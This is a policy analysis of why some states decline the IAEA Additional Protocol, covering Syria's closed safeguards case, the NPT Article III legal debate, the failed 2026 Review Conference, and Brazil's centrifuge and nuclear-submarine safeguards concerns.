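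Syria then handed over the design information and material accounts that the Board had been asking for since 2011, and on 9 September 2026 the Board agreed by consensus to end the finding of non-compliance. The uranium remains in Syria under IAEA surveillance. Some sample results were still pending, and Grossi said he had no mandate at that point to look further into North Korea's alleged role. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, argued that the full scope of the reactor and reprocessing project was still unknown.

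Syria had not signed the Protocol by then, and there is no sign that it has promised to. At that Board meeting, Britain's representative, Farrey, hoped it would sign (*Syria*, 2026), and the European Union pressed it to do so "without delay" (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)*, 2026). Syria's public commitments have been to the NPT and its existing safeguards agreement. Judging by Fares's report (*Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file*, 2026), Al-Shaibani did not mention the Protocol in his speech to the IAEA's General Conference on 14 September, but he called for all nuclear facilities in the Middle East "without exception" to come under safeguards, which is close to Egypt's position.

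Syria signed two other documents with the IAEA that week, and neither gives inspectors more access, though headlines about a new nuclear agreement may suggest otherwise. One was a programme of technical cooperation for 2026–2031, covering fields such as health, farming and water, and the other set up a network of research reactors in Asia and the Pacific (Anews' *Syria says cooperation with UN agency supports transfer of peaceful nuclear technology* (2026)).

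The Board arguably missed a chance by giving up its strongest leverage over Syria, the finding of non-compliance, without getting the Protocol in return. The EU had already restored its full cooperation agreement in May. On the other hand, Syria had done what the 2011 resolution required, and a new demand at the last moment would have been hard to defend, especially as the Protocol is voluntary. It would also have been awkward for the four states that drafted the resolution, since two of them, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, have no Protocol themselves.

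Syria's lack of an Additional Protocol still matters. Seventy-three tonnes of uranium metal lay undeclared there for years under ordinary safeguards, and the IAEA learned of it because a new government chose to disclose it. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Nordic and Baltic States* (2026) argues that the Protocol would let the agency give broader assurance as Syria develops its nuclear work. The present openness depends largely on al-Sharaa's government, and a later one could return to the minimum that the ordinary agreement requires.

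### Capacity, bargaining or principle

Most of the 33 small states are probably still outside because they lack capacity or have no reason to hurry. Seventeen are Pacific island states or members of the Caribbean Community, with few officials to spare for nuclear paperwork. Somalia and Guinea were in much the same position until 2026, so states like these can join without any change of policy.

The explanation is weaker for Qatar and Oman, which can afford the lawyers. Both belong to the Arab League, and half of the League's 22 members are outside the Protocol, compared with a quarter of states generally. Egypt's complaint about Israel may therefore have some influence even in countries with nothing to inspect. It can't be decisive, because the other half, including Iraq, Jordan, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates, have joined. War is also enough to explain the delay in Sudan and Yemen.

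Iran and Saudi Arabia are the clearest cases of states bargaining over the Protocol. Iran stopped applying it in 2021 during its dispute over sanctions, and Saudi Arabia has been negotiating for American nuclear technology. Belarus is probably bargaining too. Syria could do the same if it decides to seek a power reactor, since several governments have openly asked it to adopt the Protocol. Malaysia and Algeria are harder to classify, because both have had ample time to adopt it and neither obviously wants anything in return.

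Brazil and Egypt both give reasons of principle, Brazil citing disarmament and Egypt citing Israel. Argentina's position is closely tied to Brazil's through their joint inspectorate. Outsiders cannot easily tell principle from bargaining, since a government that wants a better offer has good reason to present its refusal as principled. But the demands differ in who could meet them, because the United States can offer Saudi Arabia reactors but cannot deliver the Israeli policy that Egypt wants.

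## Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty require the Protocol?

Governments that stay outside the Protocol often give a legal reason as well as a political one. They argue that Article III of the NPT requires only a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which they already have. They are right about the text of the treaty. Supporters of the Protocol have a much stronger case that inspectors need it than that states have promised to accept it, and most do not claim outright that the treaty makes it compulsory. They call it the "standard" instead, and diplomats have argued at length since 2000 over that word and a few others.

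### The case that Article III has grown

Under Article III, a state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards "as set forth in an agreement" that it negotiates with the IAEA, in accordance with the agency's Statute and "the Agency's safeguards system". The safeguards are meant to verify that the state keeps its promises under the treaty, in order to prevent it from diverting nuclear energy to weapons. They must cover all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities.

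The argument that the treaty requires the Protocol starts from the words "safeguards system" in Article III, which doesn't tie them to a document or a date. When the first states signed the treaty in 1968, the agency's system was a set of rules for particular plants and shipments. INFCIRC/153, the model for every comprehensive agreement, was issued in 1971, a year after the treaty entered into force. The drafters must therefore have expected the system to change, and on this view it changed again in 1997, when the Board approved the model Protocol.

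A state that joins the NPT promises not to make nuclear weapons, and checking only the material it has declared cannot show that it is keeping that promise, as Iraq demonstrated. The IAEA reaches a conclusion about undeclared activities only where both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol are in force. That would mean only the two together fulfil the purpose of Article III. The European Union came close to this position in June 2026, when it told the Board that the two agreements "represent the current verification standard under the NPT" and called Protocols indispensable for credible assurance about undeclared material.

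The safeguards system can develop, but this does not oblige states to accept the Protocol, because under Article III the system reaches a state through an agreement which that state has negotiated. The article also requires talks to begin within a set period and the agreement to enter into force within eighteen months of their start. That timetable suits a single agreement much better than a series that a state must keep signing as the agency's methods improve.

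Later practice supports the same reading. Under INFCIRC/153, both the state and the agency must agree to any amendment to a comprehensive agreement. For example, the Board revised the small quantities protocol in 2005 but could not impose the new text on states that kept the old one. In 1997 the Board called the model Additional Protocol a standard for what a Protocol must contain, but this did not settle which states must have one.

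The argument from purpose has a different weakness. Even if inspectors cannot do their job properly without the Protocol, that gives states a reason to accept it but doesn't show that they already have. Many treaties give inspectors too little power to achieve the treaty's aims. States usually remedy this by negotiating more power for inspectors, as the IAEA's members did in the 1990s.

### What a comprehensive agreement already covers

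The opposing view is that a state is bound only by what it has agreed to, and that a comprehensive agreement fulfils Article III. This reading of Article III is hard to fault. Argentina and Saudi Arabia took this position at the NPT Review Conference in May 2026, according to the UN's *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), an unofficial machine transcript of one day's debate.

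Russia's delegate went further, saying that comprehensive agreements did not originally provide for checking undeclared activities. He said that nobody had given the IAEA "policing functions" when the treaty was written, and that these came later with the Protocol. He wanted the conference to say that the assurance from ordinary safeguards applies to declared facilities.

Paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153 contradicts him. It gives the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards are applied to all source or special fissionable material in all the state's peaceful activities. The word "declared" does not appear in it. The same model agreement also provides for special inspections, which would make little sense if the agency had no authority to look beyond a state's own reports. In 1995, two years before the model Protocol existed, the Board confirmed that safeguards under these agreements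 should verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct.

But paragraph 2 also requires the IAEA to do all this "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement", so the agency has a broad task but only the limited tools in the rest of the document. The IAEA recognised this gap in the mid-1990s, when it separated the proposed reforms it could carry out under existing agreements from those that needed new legal authority, which became the Protocol.

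Lawyers have argued over this paragraph mainly because of Iran. Daniel Joyner, an American legal scholar, has argued that the IAEA exceeds its mandate when it assesses whether a state without the Protocol has undeclared material. Laura Rockwood, the agency's chief legal drafter of the model Protocol, has defended the wider reading, that the agency's task always included checking that a state's declarations are complete. The text and the Board's decisions support Rockwood's reading. But it does not make the Protocol compulsory, because a state can be obliged to help the IAEA find undeclared material without being obliged to grant the specific access rights in the Protocol.

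Each side's view of ordinary safeguards therefore helps the other side's argument about the Protocol. The Protocol's supporters usually insist that ordinary safeguards extend to undeclared material, which makes it easier to say that a comprehensive agreement satisfies Article III by itself. Russia says ordinary safeguards stop at declared material, but that would leave a large gap in the treaty's verification and strengthen the case for something more. Russia's reading would also weaken the IAEA's position in states that have no Protocol. The agency would have had much less reason, for example, to press Syria for years about an undeclared reactor.

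### From "integral part" to "sovereign decision"

The wording of Review Conference documents matters legally as well as politically. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty should take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and of later practice that shows such agreement. No Review Conference has adopted a final document stating that Article III requires the Protocol. Such a statement would be strong evidence for that reading, because the conferences decide by consensus.

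The Final Document of 2000 went furthest towards treating the Protocol as a treaty requirement. It fully endorsed the measures in the model Protocol and said they were being introduced as an "integral part" of the IAEA's safeguards system. Since Article III refers to that system, supporters could link the Protocol to Article III. The conference did not make that link itself or declare that states without a Protocol were falling short of their obligations.

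By 2010 the holdouts had won back some ground. The part of that year's Final Document that reviews the treaty's operation attributes the "integral part" view to numerous states, where the 2000 text had stated it in the conference's own name. It adds that concluding a Protocol is the "sovereign decision" of any state, though a Protocol is a legal obligation once in force. The president issued this review on his own responsibility. What the parties agreed by consensus was a plan of 64 actions, several of which concern safeguards:

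- Action 24 repeats earlier calls for comprehensive safeguards on all material in peaceful activities, in accordance with Article III.
- Action 25 "urges" the states without a comprehensive agreement in force to bring one into force without further delay.
- Action 28 "encourages" states without a Protocol to conclude one as soon as possible, and to apply it provisionally in the meantime.
- Action 29 asks the IAEA to help states with both agreements, but calls for measures to universalise only the comprehensive one.
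- Action 30 calls for wider safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states, and for universal application of both agreements once nuclear weapons have been eliminated.

Every party, including Brazil, Egypt and Iran, accepted a call to join the Protocol, which was a gain for its supporters. The holdouts gained from the difference between "urges" and "encourages", which is small in ordinary English but fits a distinction between a duty and an option. The Arab states have since come to favour Action 30. Its more natural reading is that today's nuclear-weapon states should accept the full set of safeguards once they have disarmed. It could also be read to mean that the Protocol need not become universal until the last warhead is gone, but that is hard to reconcile with "as soon as possible" in Action 28.

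Russia blocked the 2022 conference's draft over references to Ukraine's occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, so the draft has no standing as an agreed text, but it shows what many delegations were ready to accept. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(4) Cooperation with the IAEA* (2023) quotes its key sentences. They repeat the 2010 position that joining the Protocol is a sovereign decision that creates a legal obligation, and they encourage the remaining states to join.

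Meanwhile, the word "standard" had entered the debate through the IAEA's General Conference. A safeguards resolution quoted in the same report describes the two agreements together, for a state that has both in force, as the "enhanced verification standard for that State". The European Union's phrase, the "current verification standard under the NPT", isn't limited to those states. It implies that a country without the Protocol falls below the standard for the whole treaty, whereas the resolution only places that country outside the enhanced standard. The EU doesn't call this a breach, but its wording makes it sound like a failing.

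### The debate of May 2026

On 18 May 2026, according to the UN transcript, delegates went through the second revision of that year's draft paragraph by paragraph. The draft described comprehensive agreements as "legally required" under Article III, but said they gave only limited assurance about undeclared activities. It used the General Conference's phrase about an enhanced standard and encouraged states without a Protocol to conclude one. It called the decision to do so both sovereign and "voluntary", while the quoted sentences of the 2022 draft did not include the word "voluntary".

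Japan and France wanted "voluntary" removed, while Brazil, Argentina, Russia and the Arab states wanted it kept and moved to the front of the passage on the Protocol. France said the word was redundant next to "sovereign", and Australia agreed. But the two words mean different things. "Sovereign" means that the government takes the decision, even if it is already obliged to decide a certain way, while "voluntary" implies that it can refuse without breaking any rule.

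Britain suggested softening the phrase "legally required" and presented the change as a technical correction. Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, objected that this would weaken the status of comprehensive agreements. States that have stayed out of the Protocol have a clear interest in strong language, because the more firmly the conference describes the comprehensive agreement as the legal requirement, the more optional the Protocol looks.

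The Arab Group also wanted to delete the statement that ordinary safeguards gave limited assurance about undeclared activities. Saudi Arabia explained that the statement would give the impression that a comprehensive agreement was not enough. It does give that impression, but it is also accurate, and the 2000 conference had already accepted it. In its own proposal for another paragraph, Russia conceded that the Protocol enables the IAEA to provide more assurance about undeclared material. The two sides disagree much less about what the Protocol does than about whether the treaty therefore requires it.

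France then tried to add that only the two agreements together allow the IAEA to draw the broader conclusion. This correctly describes the agency's practice, but Brazil and Egypt rejected it because France had taken the wording from the IAEA's safeguards glossary, which member states have never approved. They did not want a definition written by the agency's staff to become an agreed interpretation of the treaty.

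States that have the Protocol took different positions in the debate. Russia and Cameroon both have Protocols in force. Cameroon nevertheless asked the conference to drop the phrase "enhanced verification standard" because it might imply a hidden obligation or a condition for nuclear trade, and wanted the text to encourage states only to "consider" joining. Mexico, another Protocol state, was content with the word "voluntary". The United States asked for no change to the paragraphs on the Protocol, although it has done more than any other government to promote it.

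The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, sides with the holdouts on the legal question. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace, it insists on a clear distinction between legal obligations and voluntary confidence-building measures, and says the voluntary measures must not become legal obligations. Its members are less united than this position suggests. Indonesia spoke for the group at a preparatory meeting in 2024, according to a UN record, yet the Hiroshima report lists Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates among nineteen countries that regard the Protocol as an integral part of the safeguards system. The group's common position also has to satisfy Egypt and Iran, so it is better evidence of what members will accept than of what most of them want.

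South Africa, also a member, has had a Protocol since 2002 and supports universal adoption, but it continues to describe the Protocol as voluntary. These views are consistent, and together they fit the texts better than any other position. Holdouts also have less reason to object to this position than to the EU's formula, because they can accept it without admitting that they have been failing to meet their obligations for decades.

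### How the 2026 conference failed

After the debate, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut the draft from 93 operative paragraphs to 45 in its third revision, according to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026). At the next plenary, he asked delegations to stop trying to improve each paragraph and to consider whether they could live with the whole (UN transcript, 2026). The final version, which the UN calls Rev.4 and some observers call CRP.4, followed on the last day, 22 May.

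Viet never put the draft to a decision because he had realised there was no consensus, so "No one [state] blocked consensus", as he told reporters. He said a very important reason was a line in paragraph 15 stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats said the United States insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the document, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Iran refused to be named and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that the paragraph was the only one still in brackets, which usually mark unresolved text.

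Iran was probably not the only obstacle. Viet mentioned difficulties with more than one section. Apparently at Russia's insistence, the last draft dropped the paragraph on North Korea's weapons and the reference to the IAEA's safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, which upset South Korea, Japan and several European states. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the conflict over Iran the primary cause of the failure, but adds that the conference might otherwise have failed over something else. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, argues in an angry opinion piece, *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026), that Iran was the trigger and the nuclear powers' refusal to accept disarmament commitments was the underlying problem.

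None of these explanations involves the Protocol. The American delegate said his government had been prepared to join a consensus on the final draft, according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and Russia regretted that Viet had not put it forward for adoption. The European Union's representative thought the language on safeguards could have been stronger, but the EU did not publicly oppose the text. The conference is therefore not evidence that the parties cannot agree on anything about the Protocol. They had tolerated the 2010 wording for sixteen years and might well have accepted something close to it again.

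The failure still leaves the Protocol's supporters with agreed language that only encourages states to join. That language comes from the 2010 action plan, which remains the last substantive outcome of any Review Conference according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), and the next conference is not due until 2031. Supporters cannot easily rely on the parties' practice to establish a duty to join either, because the Vienna Convention requires that practice to show agreement, and 45 states remain outside the Protocol, several of which openly dispute any such duty.

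### Is it fair to ask for more?

The most persuasive objection to new safeguards duties is political. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection. In return, every party promised in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, which matters most for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The Protocol adds to the duties of the states without weapons. The five have lighter versions, and the American one lets the United States keep inspectors away from activities of direct national security significance.

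Recent events have strengthened this objection. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and China is rapidly expanding its arsenal. At the 2026 conference, the five nuclear-weapon states worked to remove a request that they begin disarmament negotiations, according to Chatham House. Rauf quotes the closing American statement: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". Even the NPDI, a group of states without nuclear weapons, including Japan and Germany, that promotes both non-proliferation and disarmament, told the conference that progress on disarmament "is stalled".

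The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters at the end of the conference that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that they could neglect their own obligations and other states would still uphold theirs on non-proliferation. Her warning was about existing obligations, but it applies more strongly to the Additional Protocol, which states are free to decline.

Supporters reply that the Protocol is not a favour to the nuclear powers, because states without nuclear weapons depend on the IAEA more than the United States or Russia does. A secret weapons programme threatens its neighbours first, and those neighbours usually have no nuclear weapons and often lack the satellites and spies to detect it. In the 2026 debate, the United Arab Emirates and Argentina supported a British proposal to record the Board's finding that Iran was in non-compliance. Argentina has no Protocol,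 but it evidently sees a benefit in the agency catching violations elsewhere.

This reply is right about who benefits but doesn't fully answer the objection. A state gains from its neighbours' Protocols whether or not it has one itself. Its own Protocol benefits it less directly, because neighbours who trust its programme have less reason to start their own, and its criticism of others carries more weight. For a government with friendly neighbours, or one whose main worry is a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, that may not seem worth the extra inspections. The reply works best as an argument for all states joining together, which the treaty has no means of arranging.

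Withholding the Protocol has not achieved much. There is no sign that the nuclear powers have given up any warheads to win another ratification, and disarmament has gone badly since 2010 even though several important states have stayed out throughout. The 140 states that accepted the Protocol cannot point to any disarmament they received in exchange either. A government that thinks the NPT bargain unfair can reasonably conclude that joining would give away one of its few ways of protesting, and that refusing does it little harm as long as suppliers and allies don't insist.

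A state may not, however, suspend its comprehensive agreement because the nuclear powers are failing to disarm, since Article III does not depend on progress under Article VI. It can still decline to join the Protocol for that reason or without any reason.

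## Why does Brazil refuse to sign?

Brazil's official reason is that the nuclear-weapon states must first make progress on disarmament. Its National Defence Strategy, which the government adopted by decree in December 2008, made this a condition for any further safeguards commitment. Brazil's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a report to that year's Review Conference, repeats that Brazil will accept commitments beyond those in the NPT "only after the nuclear-weapon States have advanced" in their own disarmament.

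Brazil has set a condition for signing rather than refusing outright, but it has not said how much progress on disarmament would be enough. New START, which lowered the limits on American and Russian strategic warheads, had been in force for four years when Brazil submitted the report, and evidently it did not meet the condition. Because the government decides for itself whether the nuclear powers have done their part, it is free to sign or refuse at almost any time.

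Brazil also thinks it already made a large concession on trust when it joined the NPT in 1998. Its Congress approved accession on the understanding that effective measures would follow to end the arms race and eliminate nuclear weapons. In the 2015 report, Brazil objected to new obligations for states that had already given up the nuclear option, and wanted any new verification procedures considered alongside the nuclear powers' record on disarmament. The report attributes Brazil's 1998 change of policy partly to the easing of tensions after the Cold War, when disarmament seemed to be going well.

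At the 2026 Review Conference, Brazil relied more on legal arguments. Brazil (2026) told the committee on non-proliferation on 5 May that comprehensive safeguards agreements "remain the verification standard required under Article III". It said that adopting an Additional Protocol is a voluntary, sovereign decision, and that no one could make it a condition for exercising rights under the treaty. The main right concerned is the peaceful use of nuclear energy under Article IV, which Brazil (2026) described to another committee the same day as "neither conditional nor derivative". This matters to a country with its own uranium and enrichment plants, which does not want its access to foreign technology to depend on signing.

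Brazil cited the 2010 Final Document in support but did not mention that the same document encourages states to sign. Other governments have continued to encourage states to do so. In November 2025, during a Board debate about Brazil's submarine, Japan's *IAEA11月理事会(議題5(e) 海軍原子力推進(ブラジル))ステートメント* (2025) described the two agreements together as the current standard and encouraged all states to conclude them.

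### Autonomy, the navy and an unequal order

Foreign and Brazilian researchers mostly accept that the disarmament argument is sincere, but they add reasons that official statements mention less often. In 2012 and 2013, Kassenova interviewed Brazilian officials, academics and people in the nuclear industry for *An Evolving Identity* (2014), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. She also names disarmament as the primary reason, but treats it as part of a broader resentment of the nuclear order. Brazilians see that order as outdated and full of "double standards", and want a bigger role in it. Kassenova set out to relay Brazilian views, so her decision to rank disarmament first partly reflects how Brazilians prefer to explain themselves to a visitor.

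Another theme is independence. Brazil struggled to buy nuclear technology abroad and ended up developing its own. Guimarães (2025) concludes in the doctoral thesis *Australia and Brazil in the nuclear hierarchical order* that nuclear autonomy has guided Brazilian policy for decades, while Australia has relied on its allies. People who built an enrichment industry despite foreign obstruction are bound to be suspicious when the governments that obstructed them ask for a closer look.

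The navy developed Brazil's uranium conversion and enrichment technology. According to Kassenova, Brazil is the only state without nuclear weapons where the military leases enrichment technology to the civilian programme. The centrifuges that make fuel for power stations are therefore also a naval asset. This gives the admirals a strong claim to be consulted on any new inspection agreement, and they also have budgets and careers to protect.

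The refusal does not come from the navy alone. The foreign ministry was also determined not to give way in mid-2022, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil faces resistance to nuclear submarine at UN agency*, which summarised reporting by Folha de S.Paulo. The policy has outlasted several changes of government. Lula's government adopted it in 2008, Dilma Rousseff's restated it in 2015, Jair Bolsonaro's defended Brazil's right not to sign in 2022, and Lula's did the same in 2026.

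Brazil continued to refuse the Protocol under Bolsonaro, although he showed little interest in disarmament. Brazil had signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and sent it to Congress in 2018, but Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Brazil* records no progress towards ratification during his term. If disarmament were the only reason for refusing the Protocol, he might have reconsidered. He may simply have left a settled policy alone, but the navy's interests and the wish for autonomy would also explain why Brazil kept refusing.

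### The panels at Resende

Brazil's best-known dispute with the IAEA was over an enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. The plant makes fuel for power reactors, using centrifuges that the navy developed. In early 2004, as the operator prepared to start it up, the IAEA wanted its inspectors to see all the equipment. Brazil had put panels around the centrifuges and refused to remove them, saying that anyone who saw the machines could learn how they worked. Some outside analysts suspected that the real aim was to hide where the design had come from. The dispute became public that April, which was awkward because the IAEA was also investigating Iran's enrichment programme.

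Inspectors had a good reason to want to see behind the panels. Each centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so a plant pipes many together into "cascades". An operator who wanted weapons material could reconnect the cascades or run already enriched uranium through them again. Inspectors therefore look for unexpected pipes and for points where someone could add or remove material without measuring it. They have much less need to see the rotor and its bearings, which hold most of the commercial secrets.

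Brazil and the IAEA settled on that basis in November 2004, after an IAEA team visited the plant in October. Inspectors got a better view of the pipes, valves and connections, but the centrifuges stayed covered. Both sides conceded more than they had wanted to while keeping what they needed most. The plant opened in 2006.

The IAEA was entitled to inspect Resende under the agreement Brazil already had, because it was a declared plant holding nuclear material. Refusing the Protocol therefore did not prevent the dispute, and the Rio Times is misleading when it links the two. The settlement closely resembled what the Protocol calls managed access, so Brazil already has experience of hiding sensitive equipment while letting inspectors do their work.

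The Protocol would cover places that the Resende settlement did not, particularly the workshops that make centrifuges. In a 2010 article, Samuel Pinheiro Guimarães, then Lula's minister for strategic affairs, warned that inspectors would be able to arrive without notice at any industrial site that interested them, as well as at centrifuge factories and the nuclear submarine, and to examine machines and how they were made.

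He exaggerated, as the workshop with no uranium showed, but he had a point about the declarations. Brazil would have to report the scale of its centrifuge manufacturing every year, and covering the machines with panels would not conceal how many it makes.

The IAEA must keep such information confidential, though a government that distrusts the agency may not find that reassuring. The experience of other countries should reassure it more. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands also have valuable centrifuge secrets, and all three have had the Protocol in force for more than twenty years. The most damaging known theft of centrifuge designs was by A. Q. Khan, who worked for a contractor in the Netherlands in the 1970s.

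### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil has wanted a nuclear-powered submarine since 1979. The NPT does not forbid such a submarine, which would carry conventional torpedoes. But its fuel would be hard to track, because inspectors cannot visit a reactor on a submerged submarine and details of the fuel could reveal how the vessel performs.

The model comprehensive agreement addresses this problem by allowing a state to take nuclear material out of ordinary safeguards for a military use other than weapons. Brazil's version is Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement, the comprehensive agreement that Brazil and Argentina have with the IAEA and with ABACC, their joint inspectorate. Under Article 13, "special procedures" apply to the fuel while it is in use for propulsion in a submarine or prototype. The state must promise not to use the fuel for weapons during that time and agree on the procedures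 with the IAEA.

No country has ever completed such an arrangement. A working paper by Brazil (2022) outlines procedures that would let the IAEA conclude that nobody had diverted the fuel, while protecting sensitive details of the technology and the submarine's operation. ABACC would keep records of the total quantity and composition of the material. Spent fuel would cool in a pool before going into dry storage, where ordinary safeguards would resume. The navy's nuclear facilities on land would stay under safeguards throughout. Brazil points out that they are the only military facilities in the world that the IAEA safeguards.

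The submarine will run on low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. Brazil has the technology to do that. If inspectors cannot check the fuel for long periods, they must rely partly on knowing that Brazil has no secret plant that could enrich it. The IAEA cannot conclude that without the Protocol. This is the best technical argument for linking the Protocol to the submarine, and Brazil's assurances about declared facilities don't address this concern.

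Australia is a useful comparison because it has the Protocol and plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain under the AUKUS partnership. *Strengthening the NPT Safeguards Regime for Naval Nuclear Propulsion Development* (Delaflora Cassol and Revill, 2025) summarises a 2024 meeting at which Australian, Brazilian and Chinese diplomats discussed these programmes. Australia's reactors will use highly enriched uranium, which is much closer to weapons material than Brazil's fuel. But they will arrive as sealed, welded units, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or make fuel for the submarines. Its ambassador added that the fuel would need chemical processing before anyone could use it in a weapon, and that the IAEA could verify that Australia had no plant for this.

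China's ambassador argued at the same meeting that Brazil's programme was less worrying than Australia's because it uses low-enriched fuel, involves ABACC and transfers nothing from a nuclear-weapon state. The point about fuel is reasonable, but the ambassador overlooked the fact that Brazil, unlike Australia, can enrich uranium.

### How far the talks have got

Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to negotiate, and submitted a proposal in May 2022. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), a report by the director general to the Board, describes what followed. The agency visited the relevant sites that autumn and presented its own outline of safeguards measures. The parties met four more times between May 2023 and November 2024, concentrating on the prototype reactor that the navy is building on land at Iperó, in São Paulo state, and on ways to protect classified information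 about the fuel. In September 2024, Brazil supplied updated design information for the prototype, and inspectors tested a new procedure for checking the design without seeing sensitive parts.

The same report gives a small example of how one country's Protocol can help inspectors in another. In March 2024, during a visit by the French president, the press reported that France would continue to help Brazil with its nuclear-powered submarines. Brazil has no Protocol under which the IAEA could ask it for declarations, so the agency wrote to France, which has one. France replied that its cooperation concerned the conventional parts of the submarine, and that it would keep reporting anything its Protocol covered. The answer was useful but covered only what a foreign supplier had provided. Brazil is developing the reactor and its fuel itself, so no supplier's declaration will cover them.

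Japan said that Brazil's talks with the IAEA had accelerated by November 2025, and in May 2026 Brazil told the Review Conference that regular consultations were continuing. The talks had not produced an agreement by then, and they have no deadline. Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs the navy's nuclear programme, gave the submarine's timetable in a BBC News Brasil interview, which appears in Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026). The navy wants the prototype running within five years, plans to start building the hull in 2027 and expects to launch the submarine in 2037.

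The prototype also comes under Article 13, so if the navy keeps to this schedule, Brazil will need an arrangement by about 2031. The navy may well miss that date, since the original completion date was 2024 and early in 2026 it asked for an extra one billion reais (roughly 200 million dollars) to keep the programme from stopping. Work continues, and Petronotícias' *A NUCLEP DÁ UM PASSO A FRENTE PARA A CONSTRUÇÃO DO SUBMARINO* reported in September 2026 that the manufacturer Nuclep had finished its part of a test section of the hull. Lack of money has delayed the submarine far more than safeguards have, and neither side yet has a strong reason to compromise.

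### Is the Protocol the price of the submarine?

There is no public sign that the IAEA has formally demanded the Protocol in return for special procedures. The 2024 report mentions Protocols only in connection with France. Article 13 does not require one either, and Brazil is legally right to insist, in its working paper, that a state can choose nuclear propulsion without having a Protocol or becoming obliged to sign one.

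Brazil does face informal pressure to sign. Diplomats in Vienna told Folha in 2022 that approval would almost certainly require some form of additional protocol. Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had recently argued in the same newspaper for Brazil to join. Correio Braziliense reports that some people at the agency still see the Protocol as a way to resolve the submarine problem. Asked about this, Rabello said that Brazil could not negotiate or accept anything that compromised its defence.

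Governments on the Board have been more careful in public. Japan addressed its appeal to all states and did not make it a condition for Brazil. Australia's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a statement on the same agenda item, supports the talks and does not mention the Protocol. Australia has reason to be tactful because it also needs the Board to accept an arrangement for its submarines, and because it opposes any parallel process that would let other governments interfere in such negotiations.

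The Board could still raise the matter later. Once the arrangement is ready, Grossi or his successor will send it to the Board for "appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board must approve it or only take note. A majority that wanted the Protocol could object at that stage, but it would be asking Brazil for something that the legal text does not require, and other states with comprehensive agreements might worry about the precedent.

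### The debate inside Brazil

Kassenova found that Brazilian policymakers and experts disagreed about whether to sign the Protocol but hardly discussed the merits of the submarine in public. The supporters of signing have not changed official policy. Brazil reported in 2015 that it had 25 nuclear facilities under safeguards and about 60 inspections a year. Supporters can cite these figures to argue that Brazil already accepts most of the burden without getting the IAEA's best finding in return, while opponents can cite them as evidence that Brazil is open enough.

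The strongest argument for signing may be that it would help the submarine program. The IAEA could then look for undeclared enrichment, the main concern that special procedures cannot resolve, and the Board would find the arrangement easier to accept. Rabello evidently thinks the danger to naval secrets outweighs this benefit. He is well placed to judge what the navy needs to hide, but he also has an institutional interest in limiting inspectors' access.

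The subject became more sensitive in September 2025, when the energy minister, Alexandre Silveira, said that Brazil might one day need nuclear weapons to defend itself. He was speaking at a ceremony for the new heads of two regulatory agencies, one of them for nuclear safety. Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons* (2025), which draws on the newspaper Gazeta do Povo, reports that he described this as a long-term question. He acknowledged that the constitution permits only peaceful uses of nuclear energy, but expected that Congress would eventually have to review that position.

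His ministry later clarified that Brazil's use of nuclear energy remained civilian. The remarks caused speculation, but no political movement backed them. A 2020 citizens' proposal to authorise an atomic bomb had collected nearly 21,000 signatures, enough for the Senate to consider it, but five years later no senator had produced a report on it. Even if Congress changed the constitution, Brazil would still be bound by the NPT and by the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean.

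Silveira's comments are poor evidence that Brazil wants a bomb, but they weaken one of its arguments against the Protocol. Brazil told the 2026 conference that it had renounced nuclear weapons permanently and that its constitution anchored this decision, but a serving minister had just said that the constitution might have to change. Brazil's past also gives outsiders some reason for concern. From the late 1970s the armed forces ran a secret nuclear programme, which mastered enrichment and dug test shafts in the state of Pará. Brazilian experts still disagree about whether it was meant to produce a weapon. The Protocol is meant to help inspectors find secret programmes like this, and Brazil could more easily dismiss remarks like Silveira's if inspectors were free to look for one.

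### What a technical concession could settle

Managed access could address most of Brazil's concern about its centrifuges. Inspectors at Resende have worked for two decades without a full view of the machines, and Brazil could agree on a similar arrangement for the workshops with the IAEA before signing. Brazil would still be uncomfortable with the annual declarations of output, but the extra risk seems modest because the IAEA, which would receive them, already holds confidential design information about Brazil's enrichment plants.

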